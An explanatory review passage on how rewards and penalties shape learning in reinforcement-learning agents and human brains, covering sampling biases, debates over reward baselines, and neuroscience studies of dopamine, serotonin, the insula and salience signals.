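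The bias remains even if the learner tries the option less often after poor payoffs instead of abandoning it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate. With a standard deviation of 5, the final estimate averages −0.705.

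These learners weigh every payoff equally and still end up too pessimistic. A Bayesian learner, who takes the sample size into account, avoids the bias on average. But Denrell proves that with normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates below the true average for options of that kind. The bias fades in the long run if the learner keeps sampling.

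An agent that undervalues an option may avoid it and never correct the estimate, even when all the rewards are positive. For example, a robot that values one street at +1 and another at +2 may avoid the first, even if its true value is +3. A mistaken penalty is especially likely to cause this problem, because a large penalty can push an option's estimated value far below those of its rivals. For serious harms, though, a designer may want a penalty's effect to last, because a robot that returned to a dangerous street to check its estimate could hit someone.

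### Why people might learn wins better than losses

How people sample their options can also make them look as if they have separate learning rules for gains and losses. The choice task with win pairs and loss pairs often uses images, and the worse image wins only 20% of the time in a win pair or loses 80% of the time in a loss pair. People learned equally well from gains and losses in Palminteri and colleagues' experiment, but pooled results from several experiments with images show better learning for wins.

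A learner that treats wins and losses alike produces the same gap. It starts every image's estimated value at zero, learns from prediction errors about the image it chooses, and usually picks the image with the higher estimate. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the true values are 0.8 and 0.2 in the win pair and −0.2 and −0.8 in the loss pair, a difference of 0.6 in both.

The learner soon has an accurate value for the better image in each pair because it chooses that image often. The worse image keeps a value closer to zero. Suppose that value has moved only halfway from zero to its true value. In the win pair, the learner compares 0.8 with 0.1, a difference of 0.7. In the loss pair, it compares −0.2 with −0.4, a difference of 0.2, so it makes more mistakes there. An initial value of zero is too low for the win pair and too high for the loss pair, and the same problem occurs when a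 designer shifts all the rewards up or down.

The gap appears in simulations fitted to 191 people who had learned the task, and a smaller gap remains with the settings that earn the most. The model doesn't explain the few people who learned losses slightly better than wins, and it accounts for only part of the variation among the rest. It also leaves out that people may infer something about one image from the result of the other. If the explanation is right, letting people explore both images freely at the start should narrow the gap, but this prediction still needs testing. Better learning from wins is therefore weak evidence for a separate punishment system.

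### Is the difference only one of speed?

Several AI researchers have argued online about whether positive and negative motivation differ fundamentally. Gao holds that raising or lowering every reward by the same amount changes how fast an agent learns but not what it eventually learns. An agent that reinforces everything it does, and good actions more strongly, will eventually take good actions more often, because the probabilities of its actions have to add up to one. He suggests that people have a built-in baseline, roughly suited to the environment humans evolved in, and that mild depression or mania may reflect a baseline that is slightly off.

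Richard Ngo objects that this argument relies on the agent trying almost everything. A person or robot experiences only a tiny part of the world and must generalise to the rest, and a shift might then break learning altogether. In reply, Gao considers whether the baseline might have to be nearly right for learning to work in practice, but he thinks people's baselines shift quite a lot during their lives with only modest effects on how well they learn.

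Chung and colleagues' results count against Gao's claim as a general rule, because some of their agents got stuck on the worse of just two options even though the rewards were fixed. The claim is safer for algorithms that keep trying every action or have a good baseline to offset the shift. Koenig and Simmons's results don't strictly contradict the claim, since the agent may reach the goal eventually either way, but an agent that needs 10³⁰ steps instead of a million will in practice never get there. Ngo's objection seems right about agents that have to choose what to explore, although a shift can also help them.

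Steven Byrnes thinks positive and negative signals in the brain have different effects. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he compares human thought to the way a bacterium moves, swimming straight when things are going well and turning in a random direction when they aren't. In his account, a positive signal keeps the current thought or plan going, and a negative one discards it and starts a partly random search for another. The negative signal needn't be unpleasant. Someone solving an equation may consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help and drop the idea without distress.

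Byrnes's view is compatible with much of Gao's. Byrnes sets the line between "continue" and "try something else" at the estimated value of a new random plan, which works like a baseline. If every outcome improved by the same amount and the estimate rose by that amount too, the agent would continue and switch exactly as before. Outcomes above the line would still have different effects from outcomes below it. The softmax robot shows a similar difference, but it usually replaces a penalised action with an old habit rather than a new random plan.

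Alex Turner accepts that the zero point may not matter for an optimal policy, but he thinks it can affect what a trained agent does in new situations. Rewarding a child for drinking juice may strengthen a general tendency to approach juice, while a penalty weakens it. The order and sign of the rewards could therefore leave two agents with different habits, even if they had the same incentives. Chung and colleagues' experiments with two or three fixed options can't test this, because the agent never meets a new situation. A better test would take an agent that generalises widely, such as a language model, train one copy mostly on rewards and another mostly on penalties, and compare them on new tasks.

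## Does the brain have a separate system for punishment?

The equations of reinforcement learning need only one signal for good and bad outcomes, but the brain carries signals with neurons, which can't fire at a negative rate. Neuroscientists have therefore looked for an opponent system that does for punishment what dopamine neurons seem to do for reward. Palminteri and Pessiglione reviewed studies of drugs and brain damage in people and found some support for every candidate they considered. Damage to certain regions can impair learning from losses without affecting learning from gains, but researchers still disagree about whether these regions form a separate system.

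### Two theories with the same name

"Opponent process" can mean either of two theories. The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed one in 1974 to explain how feelings change over time. Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine*, illustrate it with hungry people who get pieces of breakfast cereal at random moments. Their pleasure peaks soon after the cereal starts arriving, then declines to a steady level. When the cereal stops, they are upset for a while and then return to normal.

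In Solomon and Corbit's model, the cereal sets off a fast pleasant process and a slow unpleasant one, and the feeling at any moment is the difference between them. Suppose the fast process stays at 10 while the cereal keeps coming, and the slow one covers half the remaining distance to 6 every minute:

| Moment | Fast process | Slow process | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal starts | 10 | 0 | +10 |
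| One minute later | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| Two minutes later | 10 | 4.5 | +5.5 |
| Much later | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Cereal stops | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| One minute after that | 0 | 3 | −3 |

If the cereal had stopped after one minute, the feeling would have dropped only to −3, so a short treat leaves a milder letdown. The model also covers unpleasant events, predicting relief when a long series of shocks ends. Solomon and Corbit applied it to cases as different as brief shocks and drug addiction. However, Stephen Grossberg and his colleagues explained the same pattern by slow adaptation in the system that responded to the original event, so the rebound doesn't prove that a slow opponent has built up.

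Daw and colleagues' own theory is about which chemicals carry the prediction error. They propose that dopamine shares the job with serotonin, another neuromodulator (a chemical that adjusts the activity of neurons across large parts of the brain). The full error is the difference between the two signals:

$$\delta = \delta_{DA} - \delta_{5HT}$$

Here DA stands for dopamine and 5HT for serotonin. To get each signal, they start from an ordinary prediction error in which an unpleasant event a counts as a negative reward:

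$$\delta_p(t) = r(t) - a(t) + V(t+1) - V(t)$$

They then split this error into its positive part, [δₚ]⁺, and the size of its negative part, [δₚ]⁻. Most of the positive part goes to dopamine and most of the negative part to serotonin:

$$\delta_{DA} = w[\delta_p]^+ - (1-w)[\delta_p]^- + \bar a$$

$$\delta_{5HT} = w[\delta_p]^- - (1-w)[\delta_p]^+ + \bar r$$

The weight w sets how cleanly dopamine and serotonin divide reward and punishment between them, and r̄ and ā are slow running averages of reward and punishment. If w is 0.8 and we ignore the averages, an unexpected harm with an error of −5 gives a dopamine signal of −1 and a serotonin signal of +4. Subtracting the serotonin signal from the dopamine signal gives −5 again. Daw and colleagues needed w to be below 1 because dopamine neurons pause when an expected reward fails to arrive.

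In this theory, dopamine carries the average punishment and serotonin the average reward, the reverse of what one might expect. Serotonin's average corresponds to Solomon and Corbit's slow process. It rises while the cereal keeps coming, which reduces the total signal, and it is the only signal left when the cereal stops. The match isn't perfect, because the error averages zero once the average has caught up, whereas Solomon and Corbit's eaters still feel some pleasure. Dopamine's role helps explain why its levels in animals rise after repeated shocks to the feet, when a reward signal should fall. The theory says that this rise is slow and that any quick response to a shock should be a dip in dopamine.

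Daw and colleagues call the quick serotonin signal speculative. Recordings from serotonin neurons had shown only a few hints of it, and cells in one part of the serotonin system hardly responded to painful stimuli.

Even if the theory is right and the brain uses a separate chemical to signal bad outcomes, the brain would still treat a penalty as a negated reward. Punishment enters the theory's equations as a negative reward, there is one value V, and the two chemical signals add up to one error.

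### The limits of a firing rate

The usual argument for an opponent system is that dopamine neurons fire too slowly at rest to distinguish large losses by slowing down further. Suppose a neuron fires 5 times a second at rest, can reach 25, and changes its rate by one spike per second for every euro by which an outcome differs from what the person expected. It can distinguish a surprise gain of €5 from one of €20. But a surprise loss of €5 silences it, so it can't distinguish that loss from one of €50. A second group of neurons that fires faster for bad outcomes would be able to signal the difference.

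Other researchers reply that the length of the pause could indicate the size of the loss, with bigger losses causing longer pauses. Palminteri and Pessiglione include this in their case against a separate opponent system. The habenula, a small structure near the middle of the brain, could produce the pauses, since it inhibits dopamine neurons in monkeys when an expected reward doesn't come. In people it also responds to electric shocks. In 2002, Daw and colleagues were unconvinced that pauses could carry this information, because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest and nobody had shown that downstream neurons could detect a pause or act on it.

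The limited range of firing rates could explain why a brain would use two channels for one signed number, but not why it would learn about harms separately or not trade them against rewards. The argument also doesn't apply to every part of the brain. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that is more active for things people value, have had trouble learning from negative feedback. Palminteri and Pessiglione suggest that some cortical areas may code more precisely when their firing decreases.

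### Can dopamine do the whole job?

If dopamine alone teaches people about gains and losses, drugs that raise it should improve learning from gains and impair learning from losses. Researchers can test this in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons and is treated with drugs that boost dopamine. In one experiment, patients did a learning task once on their medication and once off it. They learned about pairs of symbols that could each win or lose a point, then chose between new pairings without feedback. On medication they were better at picking the best symbol, and off it they were better at avoiding the worst. Researchers have since repeated the finding several times.

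Palminteri and Pessiglione's group added patients with Tourette syndrome, whose symptoms point to too much dopamine and whose drugs block it. Their task kept wins and losses in separate pairs and showed the cues too briefly for patients to see them consciously. The two illnesses gave opposite results:

| Patients | Likely dopamine level | Learned better from |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, untreated | Low | Losses |
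| Parkinson's, treated | High | Gains |
| Tourette, untreated | High | Gains |
| Tourette, treated | Low | Losses |

A single dopamine signal can explain all four rows. When the background dopamine level is low, a burst doesn't rise high enough to reinforce a choice, and when the level is high, a dip doesn't fall low enough to discourage one. This fits the Go and No Go pathways of the OpAL model, if dopamine carries the prediction error. Genetic studies link variants of the dopamine receptors in the Go pathway to reward seeking, and variants of those in the No Go pathway to avoidance.

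Dopamine's effect on learning from losses is less reliable. Raising dopamine improved learning from gains in almost every study, but in several it had no effect on avoiding losses, even at doses that worked for gains. In another study of Parkinson's patients, medication improved reward seeking only in those with dopamine dysregulation syndrome, who take their drugs compulsively, and impaired avoidance only in those without it. If the same signal drove both kinds of learning, we would expect the two effects to appear together more often.

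### Other candidates

Unlike the rest, some dopamine neurons might fire more for bad outcomes. Researchers have recorded such cells in monkeys, in a separate part of the midbrain. Brain scans in people also hint at a division within the striatum, a deep brain structure that receives much of the dopamine and helps select actions. Its lower part seems more involved in gaining rewards and its upper part in avoiding punishments.

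If these neurons taught avoidance, boosting dopamine should sometimes improve avoidance learning, but Palminteri and Pessiglione knew of no drug study that found this. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, accepts that unpleasant stimuli activate some dopamine neurons. He thinks the neurons may respond to a stimulus's physical impact or its unpleasantness, but says they don't seem to code an aversive prediction error. They may also respond to anything important, good or bad.

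Huntington's disease damages the upper striatum first, before patients have any movement symptoms, so it can be used to test what that region does. People at this early stage learned worse than healthy people from losses but not from gains. Once the disease had produced symptoms and spread to the lower striatum, patients had trouble learning from both. This supports the idea that parts of the striatum play different roles in learning from losses and gains, though it can't show that the upper part depends on a special kind of dopamine neuron.

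Serotonin is the candidate for a separate punishment system with the most theory behind it. In animals it restrains behaviour, plays a part in responses to threat, and counteracts dopamine in several brain regions. If serotonin did for punishment what dopamine does for reward, rats and people should lose their ability to learn from punishment when serotonin runs low, but the results are mixed. Daw and colleagues describe an experiment in which animals with depleted serotonin learned less fear of the place where something unpleasant happened and more fear of the specific signal that came before it. In people, changing serotonin affected only learning from punishment in some studies, learning from both punishment and reward in others, and only learning from reward in a few.

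One proposed revision is that serotonin matters when people avoid punishment by holding back, but not when they have to act. Palminteri and Pessiglione's group tested this in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were taking serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common type of antidepressant. The drugs improved learning from gains and losses by similar amounts, whether the right response was to act or to wait. Serotonin may contribute to learning about many things people prefer to avoid, including effort and delay, which would explain why it is hard to link to punishment alone.

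The last candidates lie outside the dopamine and serotonin systems. They include the amygdala, a small structure known for its part in fear, and the insula, a fold of cortex that responds to pain, among other things. Damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain impaired people's unconscious learning from punishment, while damage to the hippocampus, a nearby structure needed for memory, did not. In another study, people whose amygdala had calcified no longer showed loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

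Palminteri and Pessiglione's group gave the task with win pairs and loss pairs to patients with brain tumours. Those with a damaged insula were worse at learning from losses, but not from gains. Patients with tumours elsewhere didn't show this pattern, so a brain tumour in itself wasn't the cause. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* supports this result with brain scans, reporting that activity in the insula followed the aversive prediction error when people were trying to avoid a bad outcome. Of the four candidates, the insula has the clearest evidence that damage specifically impairs learning from losses. However, it also seems to help people learn about effort, so its role may be wider than punishment.

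### Worse learning or weaker punishment?

A patient who keeps choosing the losing symbol may not have a learning problem. Palminteri and Pessiglione point out that most deficits analysed with a model fitted a change in how strongly an outcome registers or how randomly the patient chooses, rather than a change in the learning rate.

The true values in a typical loss pair are −0.2 and −0.8. Under a softmax rule, the probability of choosing the better symbol depends on their difference, ΔV:

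$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta V/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choices are. With τ at 0.3, a person who has learned both values chooses correctly 88% of the time. Someone with a low learning rate takes longer but also reaches 88%. If each loss registers at half its size, the person learns values of −0.1 and −0.4 and stays at 73% however long the training lasts. Doubling τ while leaving the losses at full size also gives 73%.

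A weaker response to losses best fit the insula patients' choices. For people with early Huntington's disease, noisier choice between losing options fit best, which suggests that the upper striatum helps people choose the less bad option rather than learn how bad each one is. But if values start at zero in the simple model above, both explanations predict the same choices in a loss pair at every stage of training. The contrast between the insula and the striatum therefore depends on details of the fitted models, and is less certain than the finding that both groups had trouble with losses.

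A larger response to rewards also explained the effect of levodopa, a standard Parkinson's drug, better than a higher learning rate did. This weakens the claim that the drug changes the teaching signal, since it may only make a win count for more. Drugs are also an imprecise way to test this claim, because they raise or lower the level of a chemical for hours, while the signals that should drive learning last less than a second.

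The first Parkinson's task also mixed wins and losses in every pair, so a patient who avoided the worst symbol could have been learning from losses or from negative prediction errors of any kind. Using separate pairs for wins and losses only partly solves this, because people judge outcomes against what they expect. Palminteri and Pessiglione leave open whether the brain's anatomical division is between reward and punishment or between outcomes that are better and worse than expected.

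### Recordings from the cortex

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Gueguen, Lopez-Persem and colleagues (2021), in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, recorded from 1,694 sites in 20 such patients. On some trials the patients chose between two cues that could win them €1, and on others between two cues that could lose them €1. In each pair, one cue had a 75% chance of doing so and the other had a 25% chance. The patients learned equally well from gains and losses, choosing correctly on about 71% of trials in each case, but they took 1.09 seconds to choose when they could lose money and 0.70 seconds when they could win it.

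Gueguen and colleagues measured fast electrical activity, which tends to rise when nearby neurons fire more. In several areas it rose with the size of a punishment and fell with how much the patient expected one, just as it did for rewards. The signal for reward errors was stronger in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The signal for punishment errors was stronger in the front of the insula and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Which regions had the stronger signal depended on whether the patient was trying to win money or avoid losing it. If it had depended on the sign of the error, missed wins would have been grouped with losses.

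The division between reward and punishment regions is a matter of degree. *Neural interactions in the human frontal cortex dissociate reward and punishment learning* (Combrisson, Basanisi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed 248 sites in 16 of the patients. About 30% of the sites in the ventromedial area responded only to reward errors, and about 30% in the dorsolateral area responded only to punishment errors. In the insula, about 20% responded only to reward errors and about 20% only to punishment errors. About 10% of the sites in every region responded to both. In the new analysis, the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which had seemed to favour reward, carried similar amounts of information about each kind of error.

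Combrisson and colleagues found a clearer separation when they compared pairs of regions. The ventromedial and orbitofrontal areas carried overlapping information about reward errors, while the insula and dorsolateral area carried overlapping information about punishment errors. About 0.4 seconds after an outcome, activity in the insula helped to predict later activity in the dorsolateral area, more strongly when money was at risk. For rewards, activity in the ventromedial area helped to predict later activity in the orbitofrontal area, at about 0.8 seconds. These results suggest that a "punishment system" could be a pattern of communication between regions that also handle reward, but the timing doesn't prove that one area drives the other. The data also come from the same patients, so this is a reanalysis of the same experiment.

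### Dopamine measured directly

A thin carbon electrode can measure dopamine several times a second during brain surgery, whereas brain scans can't identify the chemical behind a signal. Kishida, Saez and colleagues (2016), in *Subsecond dopamine fluctuations in human striatum encode superposed error signals*, used this method in 17 people with Parkinson's disease who were betting on a market. Dopamine followed a mixture of the ordinary prediction error and a counterfactual error, which measures how much better or worse the result could have been. Decades of animal research had suggested that it would follow the ordinary prediction error alone.

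Suppose someone with $100 bets $20 on a price. If the price rises by 10%, the bet earns $2, but betting everything would have earned $10. If it falls by 10%, the person loses $2 but could have lost $10. A signal that includes these alternatives can differ considerably after the same $2 win, depending on the size of the bet. In *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016) suggest that the counterfactual part of the signal comes from a partner system that is nearly the reverse of the reward signal and well suited to predicting unpleasant events. Kishida and colleagues had also considered the simpler possibility that dopamine neurons normally behave this way and animal experiments had never tested for it.

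In *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*, Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) looked for a punishment signal with a simpler task. They used an electrode in the caudate, part of the striatum, to measure dopamine every tenth of a second in three people having surgery for essential tremor, a movement disorder that probably doesn't involve dopamine. In up to 150 trials, patients chose between two images that each won money or nothing, or two that each lost money or nothing. Later trials paired one image of each kind.

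When the researchers sorted the recordings by the ordinary prediction error, dopamine responses didn't reliably differ between positive and negative errors (p = 0.24). They did differ on trials with possible gains (p = 0.016), but not on trials with possible losses (p = 0.72). On its own, this would suggest that people learn about rewards through dopamine and about punishments through something else.

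### Learning about gains and losses separately

Sands and colleagues then tried valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, which sends positive outcomes to one learner, P, and negative outcomes to another, N. Each treats the other's outcomes as zero. Written compactly, their two prediction errors are

$$\delta^P = \max(r, 0) + \gamma_P \max_{a'} Q^P(s', a') - Q^P(s, a)$$

$$\delta^N = \max(-r, 0) + \gamma_N \max_{a'} Q^N(s', a') - Q^N(s, a)$$

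Each learner also has its own learning rate, and the person chooses based on the difference, Q^P − Q^N. Suppose the person has learned that an image loses $1 half the time. N's error is +0.5 when the image loses money and −0.5 when it doesn't. P's prediction and outcome are both zero, so its error is zero in either case.

Sorted by these errors, the recordings showed different dopamine levels for positive and negative reward errors 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the event, though the overall test was only borderline (p = 0.06). Levels for positive and negative punishment errors differed later, at 0.4 to 0.6 seconds (p = 0.0045). A computer program trained on the dopamine traces could also tell positive punishment errors from negative ones under the partitioned model, but did no better than chance under the ordinary one.

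Dopamine was lower when a punishment was worse than expected than when it was milder than expected, which a theory of negated rewards also predicts. So the recordings don't show a dopamine system that fires in response to harm. They suggest that the brain may compare losses with a separate expectation for losses before the result reaches dopamine. Even this is tentative, because the study had three patients and used one-tailed tests at several time points.

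Behaviour also supports the partitioned model. It explained choices better than the ordinary model in 11 surgical patients, including the three with dopamine recordings in the caudate, and in 42 healthy adults. *Valence-partitioned learning signals drive choice behavior and phenomenal subjective experience in humans* (Sands, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same result in 47 people in a brain scanner, and that gains and losses contributed separately to how people said they felt about an outcome. The paper argues for the model on the grounds that good and bad things often come from unrelated sources. A plant can be nutritious, toxic or both, and an animal can't tell from a single number for eating it whether to look for a way to remove the poison.

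A better fit doesn't establish that the brain has two learners. The partitioned model has two learning rates and two discount factors instead of one of each, and although the comparison accounted for this extra flexibility, the advantage could come from the different rates rather than from the split. The N equation is also odd in that it uses the value of the next action with the most expected punishment, which may not be the action the person would take. This hardly matters in a task with one choice per trial, but over a longer sequence it would make the model more pessimistic than one that subtracts expected harms from expected gains.

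Harms also still offset gains in the model, because Sands and colleagues chose subtraction as the simplest way to combine the two values and left other ways for later work. They couldn't tell whether separate groups of dopamine neurons produced the early and late signals, or whether the same neurons produced both under the control of another system. Recording the neurons' firing and dopamine release at the same time could help decide between these explanations.

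## Do reward and punishment share a signal for importance?

Some neurons fire more for both rewards and punishments, which one wouldn't expect from either a single signed error or a pair of opponent systems. These neurons may be responding to salience, which is how much something matters or demands attention, regardless of its valence (whether it is good or bad). Researchers have reported such responses in monkeys, mice and people, but they disagree about whether a shared signal for importance produces them. Such a signal couldn't by itself teach an animal what to avoid, because it leaves out valence.

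### What a recording should show

Suppose a monkey sometimes gets juice, sometimes gets nothing and sometimes gets a puff of air in the face. If it expects nothing in particular beforehand, each account predicts a different pattern of firing:

| Type of neuron | Juice | Nothing | Air puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | More | No change | Less |
| Opponent, for reward | More | No change | No change |
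| Opponent, for punishment | No change | No change | More |
| Salience | More | No change | More |

An experiment that compares only juice with nothing can't distinguish a valence neuron from a salience neuron. A salience neuron fires equally for juice and air puffs, so an experiment that compares only those two could miss it. Adding the two opponent rows together gives the salience row, which makes brain scans harder to interpret.

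### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, recorded from 103 neurons in two monkeys and identified them as dopamine neurons by their electrical properties. In some blocks of trials, three images predicted apple juice with probabilities of 100%, 50% and 0%. In other blocks, three images predicted an air puff with the same probabilities. The monkeys licked more when juice was more likely and blinked more when a puff was more likely, so they had learned what the images meant.

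The neurons responded to the air puff and to the image that predicted it in several ways:

| Event | Fired more | Fired less | No clear response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image predicting a certain air puff | 38 | 24 | 41 |
| Air puff without warning | 11 | 47 | 45 |

The 24 neurons that fired less for the image behaved like valence neurons. Their activity rose with the chance of juice and fell with the chance of a puff. The 38 that fired more behaved like salience neurons, becoming more active as the chance of either rose. The 41 that didn't respond could be opponent neurons that deal only with reward. The neurons that fired more for the image tended to lie higher and further to the side in the midbrain than those that fired less.

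The salience-like neurons fired more strongly when the monkey was quicker to look at the image, but only once the image had come to predict juice or a puff. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that when a cue appears, it helps to look first and then judge whether the cue is good or bad. They are less sure that salience explains the response to the puff itself. Far fewer neurons fired more for the puff, and those that did failed to respond when an expected puff or drink didn't arrive.

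Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, turned this into a general theory. They propose that some dopamine neurons signal value and help an animal seek goals and learn what things are worth, while others signal salience and support attention, thinking and general motivation. Both types also respond briefly to any unexpected cue that might be important. The theory is a hypothesis about what the neurons are for, and the recordings behind it don't show how behaviour changes when one type stops working.

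### Reward neurons that ignore harm

The neuroscientist Christopher Fiorillo concluded instead that dopamine neurons represent reward and are indifferent to unpleasantness. He and his colleagues gave two monkeys juice, air puffs, salty and bitter liquids, and a loud but neutral sound. They measured how much the monkeys disliked the unpleasant stimuli and used some that were about as bad as the juice was good. Otherwise, a neuron might fail to respond to a punishment just because it was too mild.

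*Two dimensions of value* (Medical Xpress, 2013) describes Fiorillo's proposal of four separate signals, for gains, losses, danger and safety. Dopamine carries evidence for reward, and another chemical presumably carries evidence against it. Serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine could carry the three signals that dopamine doesn't, but this is a guess based on their similarity to dopamine. Under this proposal, missing a drink of juice and getting an air puff affect different signals, whereas a learner that treats penalties as negated rewards registers both as shortfalls on one scale.

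Fiorillo's group can also explain why dopamine neurons sometimes fire for unpleasant events. The response begins before the brain has identified the stimulus. A sudden touch or sound might turn out to mean juice, so even a neuron that signals only reward could reasonably fire a short burst. Schultz similarly suggests that the neurons respond to physical impact.

This explanation works well for air puffs and loud sounds, but less well for Matsumoto and Hikosaka's images. An image that is always followed by a puff isn't physically stronger than one followed by a puff half the time, yet the salience-like neurons fired more for the first image. Responses to cues are therefore the main evidence that these neurons signal salience.

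### Dopamine release in mice

Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum, instead of recording the neurons that send it there. Dopamine rose more for stronger electric shocks and for larger amounts of both sugar solution and bitter quinine. A valence signal should have fallen for the shocks and the quinine.

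Mice also learned to poke their noses into a hole, either to get sugar or to avoid shocks. With sugar, dopamine behaved as a reward prediction error should. The dopamine response to the cue grew with training, and the response to the sugar shrank. With shocks, the response to the cue didn't grow, and the response to the shock increased as the mice got better at the task. The size of the response to a shock helped a computer program predict whether the mouse would respond on the next trial, which suggests that the signal is related to learning.

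A salience signal could be the size of the prediction error, ignoring its sign, so Kutlu and colleagues also tested this. They taught mice that a tone predicted a shock, then left out the shock on 20% of trials. If a shock counts as 1, a mouse that has learned the odds expects 0.8. The error is then 0.2 when the shock comes and 0.8 when it doesn't, so if dopamine tracked the size of the error, it should rise four times as much for the missing shock. Dopamine did rise when the shock was missing, but less than when the shock came.

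Kutlu and colleagues conclude that dopamine follows perceived salience, which depends on both the strength of a stimulus and its novelty. When they repeated a shock of constant strength, the dopamine response to it shrank. Adding an unfamiliar light to the tone clearly raised dopamine, although the light gave the mouse no new information about the shock. But perceived salience is harder to refute than a formula for prediction error, because it can account for both a response that shrinks with repetition and one that grows when shocks become less certain.

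The results from mice and monkeys also conflict on location. Matsumoto and Hikosaka expected value signals to go mainly to the lower striatum and salience signals to the upper striatum, but Kutlu and colleagues found salience signals in the lower part. Sands and colleagues measured dopamine in three patients' caudate, which is part of the upper striatum. Dopamine was lower when a loss was worse than expected, which looks more like valence than salience. The experiments differ in species, task and method, so there may be no single answer for dopamine as a whole.

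### Why overlap in a brain scan is weak evidence

Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which tends to increase where neurons are more active. Many studies use the monetary incentive delay task, in which a cue tells people that they can win or lose money depending on how fast they press a button. A meta-analysis of these studies, *The Neural Substrate of Reward Anticipation in Health*, found that the striatum and the front of the insula became active both when people expected a gain and when they expected a loss. The striatum's response didn't clearly differ between the two.

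This could reflect a shared salience signal or separate neurons for gains and losses, because each voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, contains many thousands of neurons. If half of them respond only to gains and half only to losses, the voxel becomes active for both, just as it would if every neuron responded to salience. People also prepare to press a button in both conditions, which could activate the same region however it processes gains and losses.

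Lake, Spielberg and colleagues (2019), in *Reward anticipation and punishment anticipation are instantiated in the brain*, designed a version of the task to examine the overlap. Their cues signalled a possible gain, a possible loss, both or neither, so they could test what happens when the two expectations occur together. Suppose a gain cue raises activity in a region by 3 and a loss cue raises it by 2. A cue for both should raise it by 5 if the two effects are independent, and by less if they inhibit each other.

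Lake and colleagues found interactions of this kind, along with regions that responded differently to expected gains and losses. They also found signs that the two had opposing effects on how regions worked together. They conclude that reward and punishment act as opponents and that shared activation is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

An interaction is not conclusive by itself, because a single salience system near its maximum would also respond to both cues together with less than the sum of its responses to each. The other two results make the opponent interpretation more plausible. The study measured what people expected, so it doesn't show which signal they learned from.

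### Separating intensity from valence

A stronger test is to look for salience and valence at the same time. In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) scanned 58 people while pumping chocolate or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, into their mouths. Participants continuously rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The signed rating measured valence, and its absolute value measured intensity, so ratings of +6 for chocolate and −6 for capsaicin have opposite valences but the same intensity.

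Out of 48 regions that earlier studies had linked to pain or pleasure, seven predicted ratings of both. They included the amygdala, the front of the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Lee and colleagues then trained two models on activity in all seven regions, one to predict intensity and the other to predict valence. The models relied on largely separate voxels within these regions. In the insula, most of the useful voxels predicted intensity, while in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex most predicted valence. Activity in the intensity pattern correlated with activity in a network involved in noticing important events, and activity in the valence pattern correlated with activity in networks linked to emotion and subjective value.

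The models' predictions were weak. For people the models hadn't seen, the average correlation between predicted and actual scores was:

| | Intensity | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Original group (58 people) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Second group (62 people) | 0.16 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ratings. The result also appeared in a second group, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the models are far from able to predict what a person feels.

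Lee and colleagues could still predict intensity almost as well when they used the other 41 regions, but their prediction of valence was no longer statistically significant. Intensity signals may be widespread because strong feelings change attention and the urge to act, and the researchers say they can't fully separate these effects from intensity itself. Each voxel also combines signals from many neurons, so an "intensity" voxel could contain separate cells for pleasure and pain.

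These results complicate the case for the insula as a punishment region. If most of its useful voxels follow intensity, it may respond to losses partly because losses matter to people. But this wouldn't easily explain why patients with insula damage had trouble learning from losses but not from gains.

### When nothing counts as a gain

Studies also disagree because people judge an outcome against what they expect, so the same outcome can be good in one experiment and bad in another. *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward* (Gross, 2006) describes an experiment by Hackjin Kim, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty in which sixteen people chose between images that could win them a dollar or, on other trials, lose them one. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that responds to monetary rewards, became more active when people won a dollar and when they avoided losing one. Its activity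 fell when they lost a dollar or failed to win one.

This is the pattern expected of a valence signal whose zero point has shifted. A salience signal should have risen for losses too. But if the researchers had averaged over all the trials on which people could lose money, and people usually avoided the loss, the region would have been more active on those trials as well as on win trials. It would then have looked as if it responded to salience.

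Neurons can behave similarly. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*, found that habenula neurons in monkeys responded most to the cue for the worst possible event, which was an air puff when puffs were possible and no juice when juice was possible. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* found that the response of dopamine neurons to unpleasant events in mice also depends on how much reward is available.

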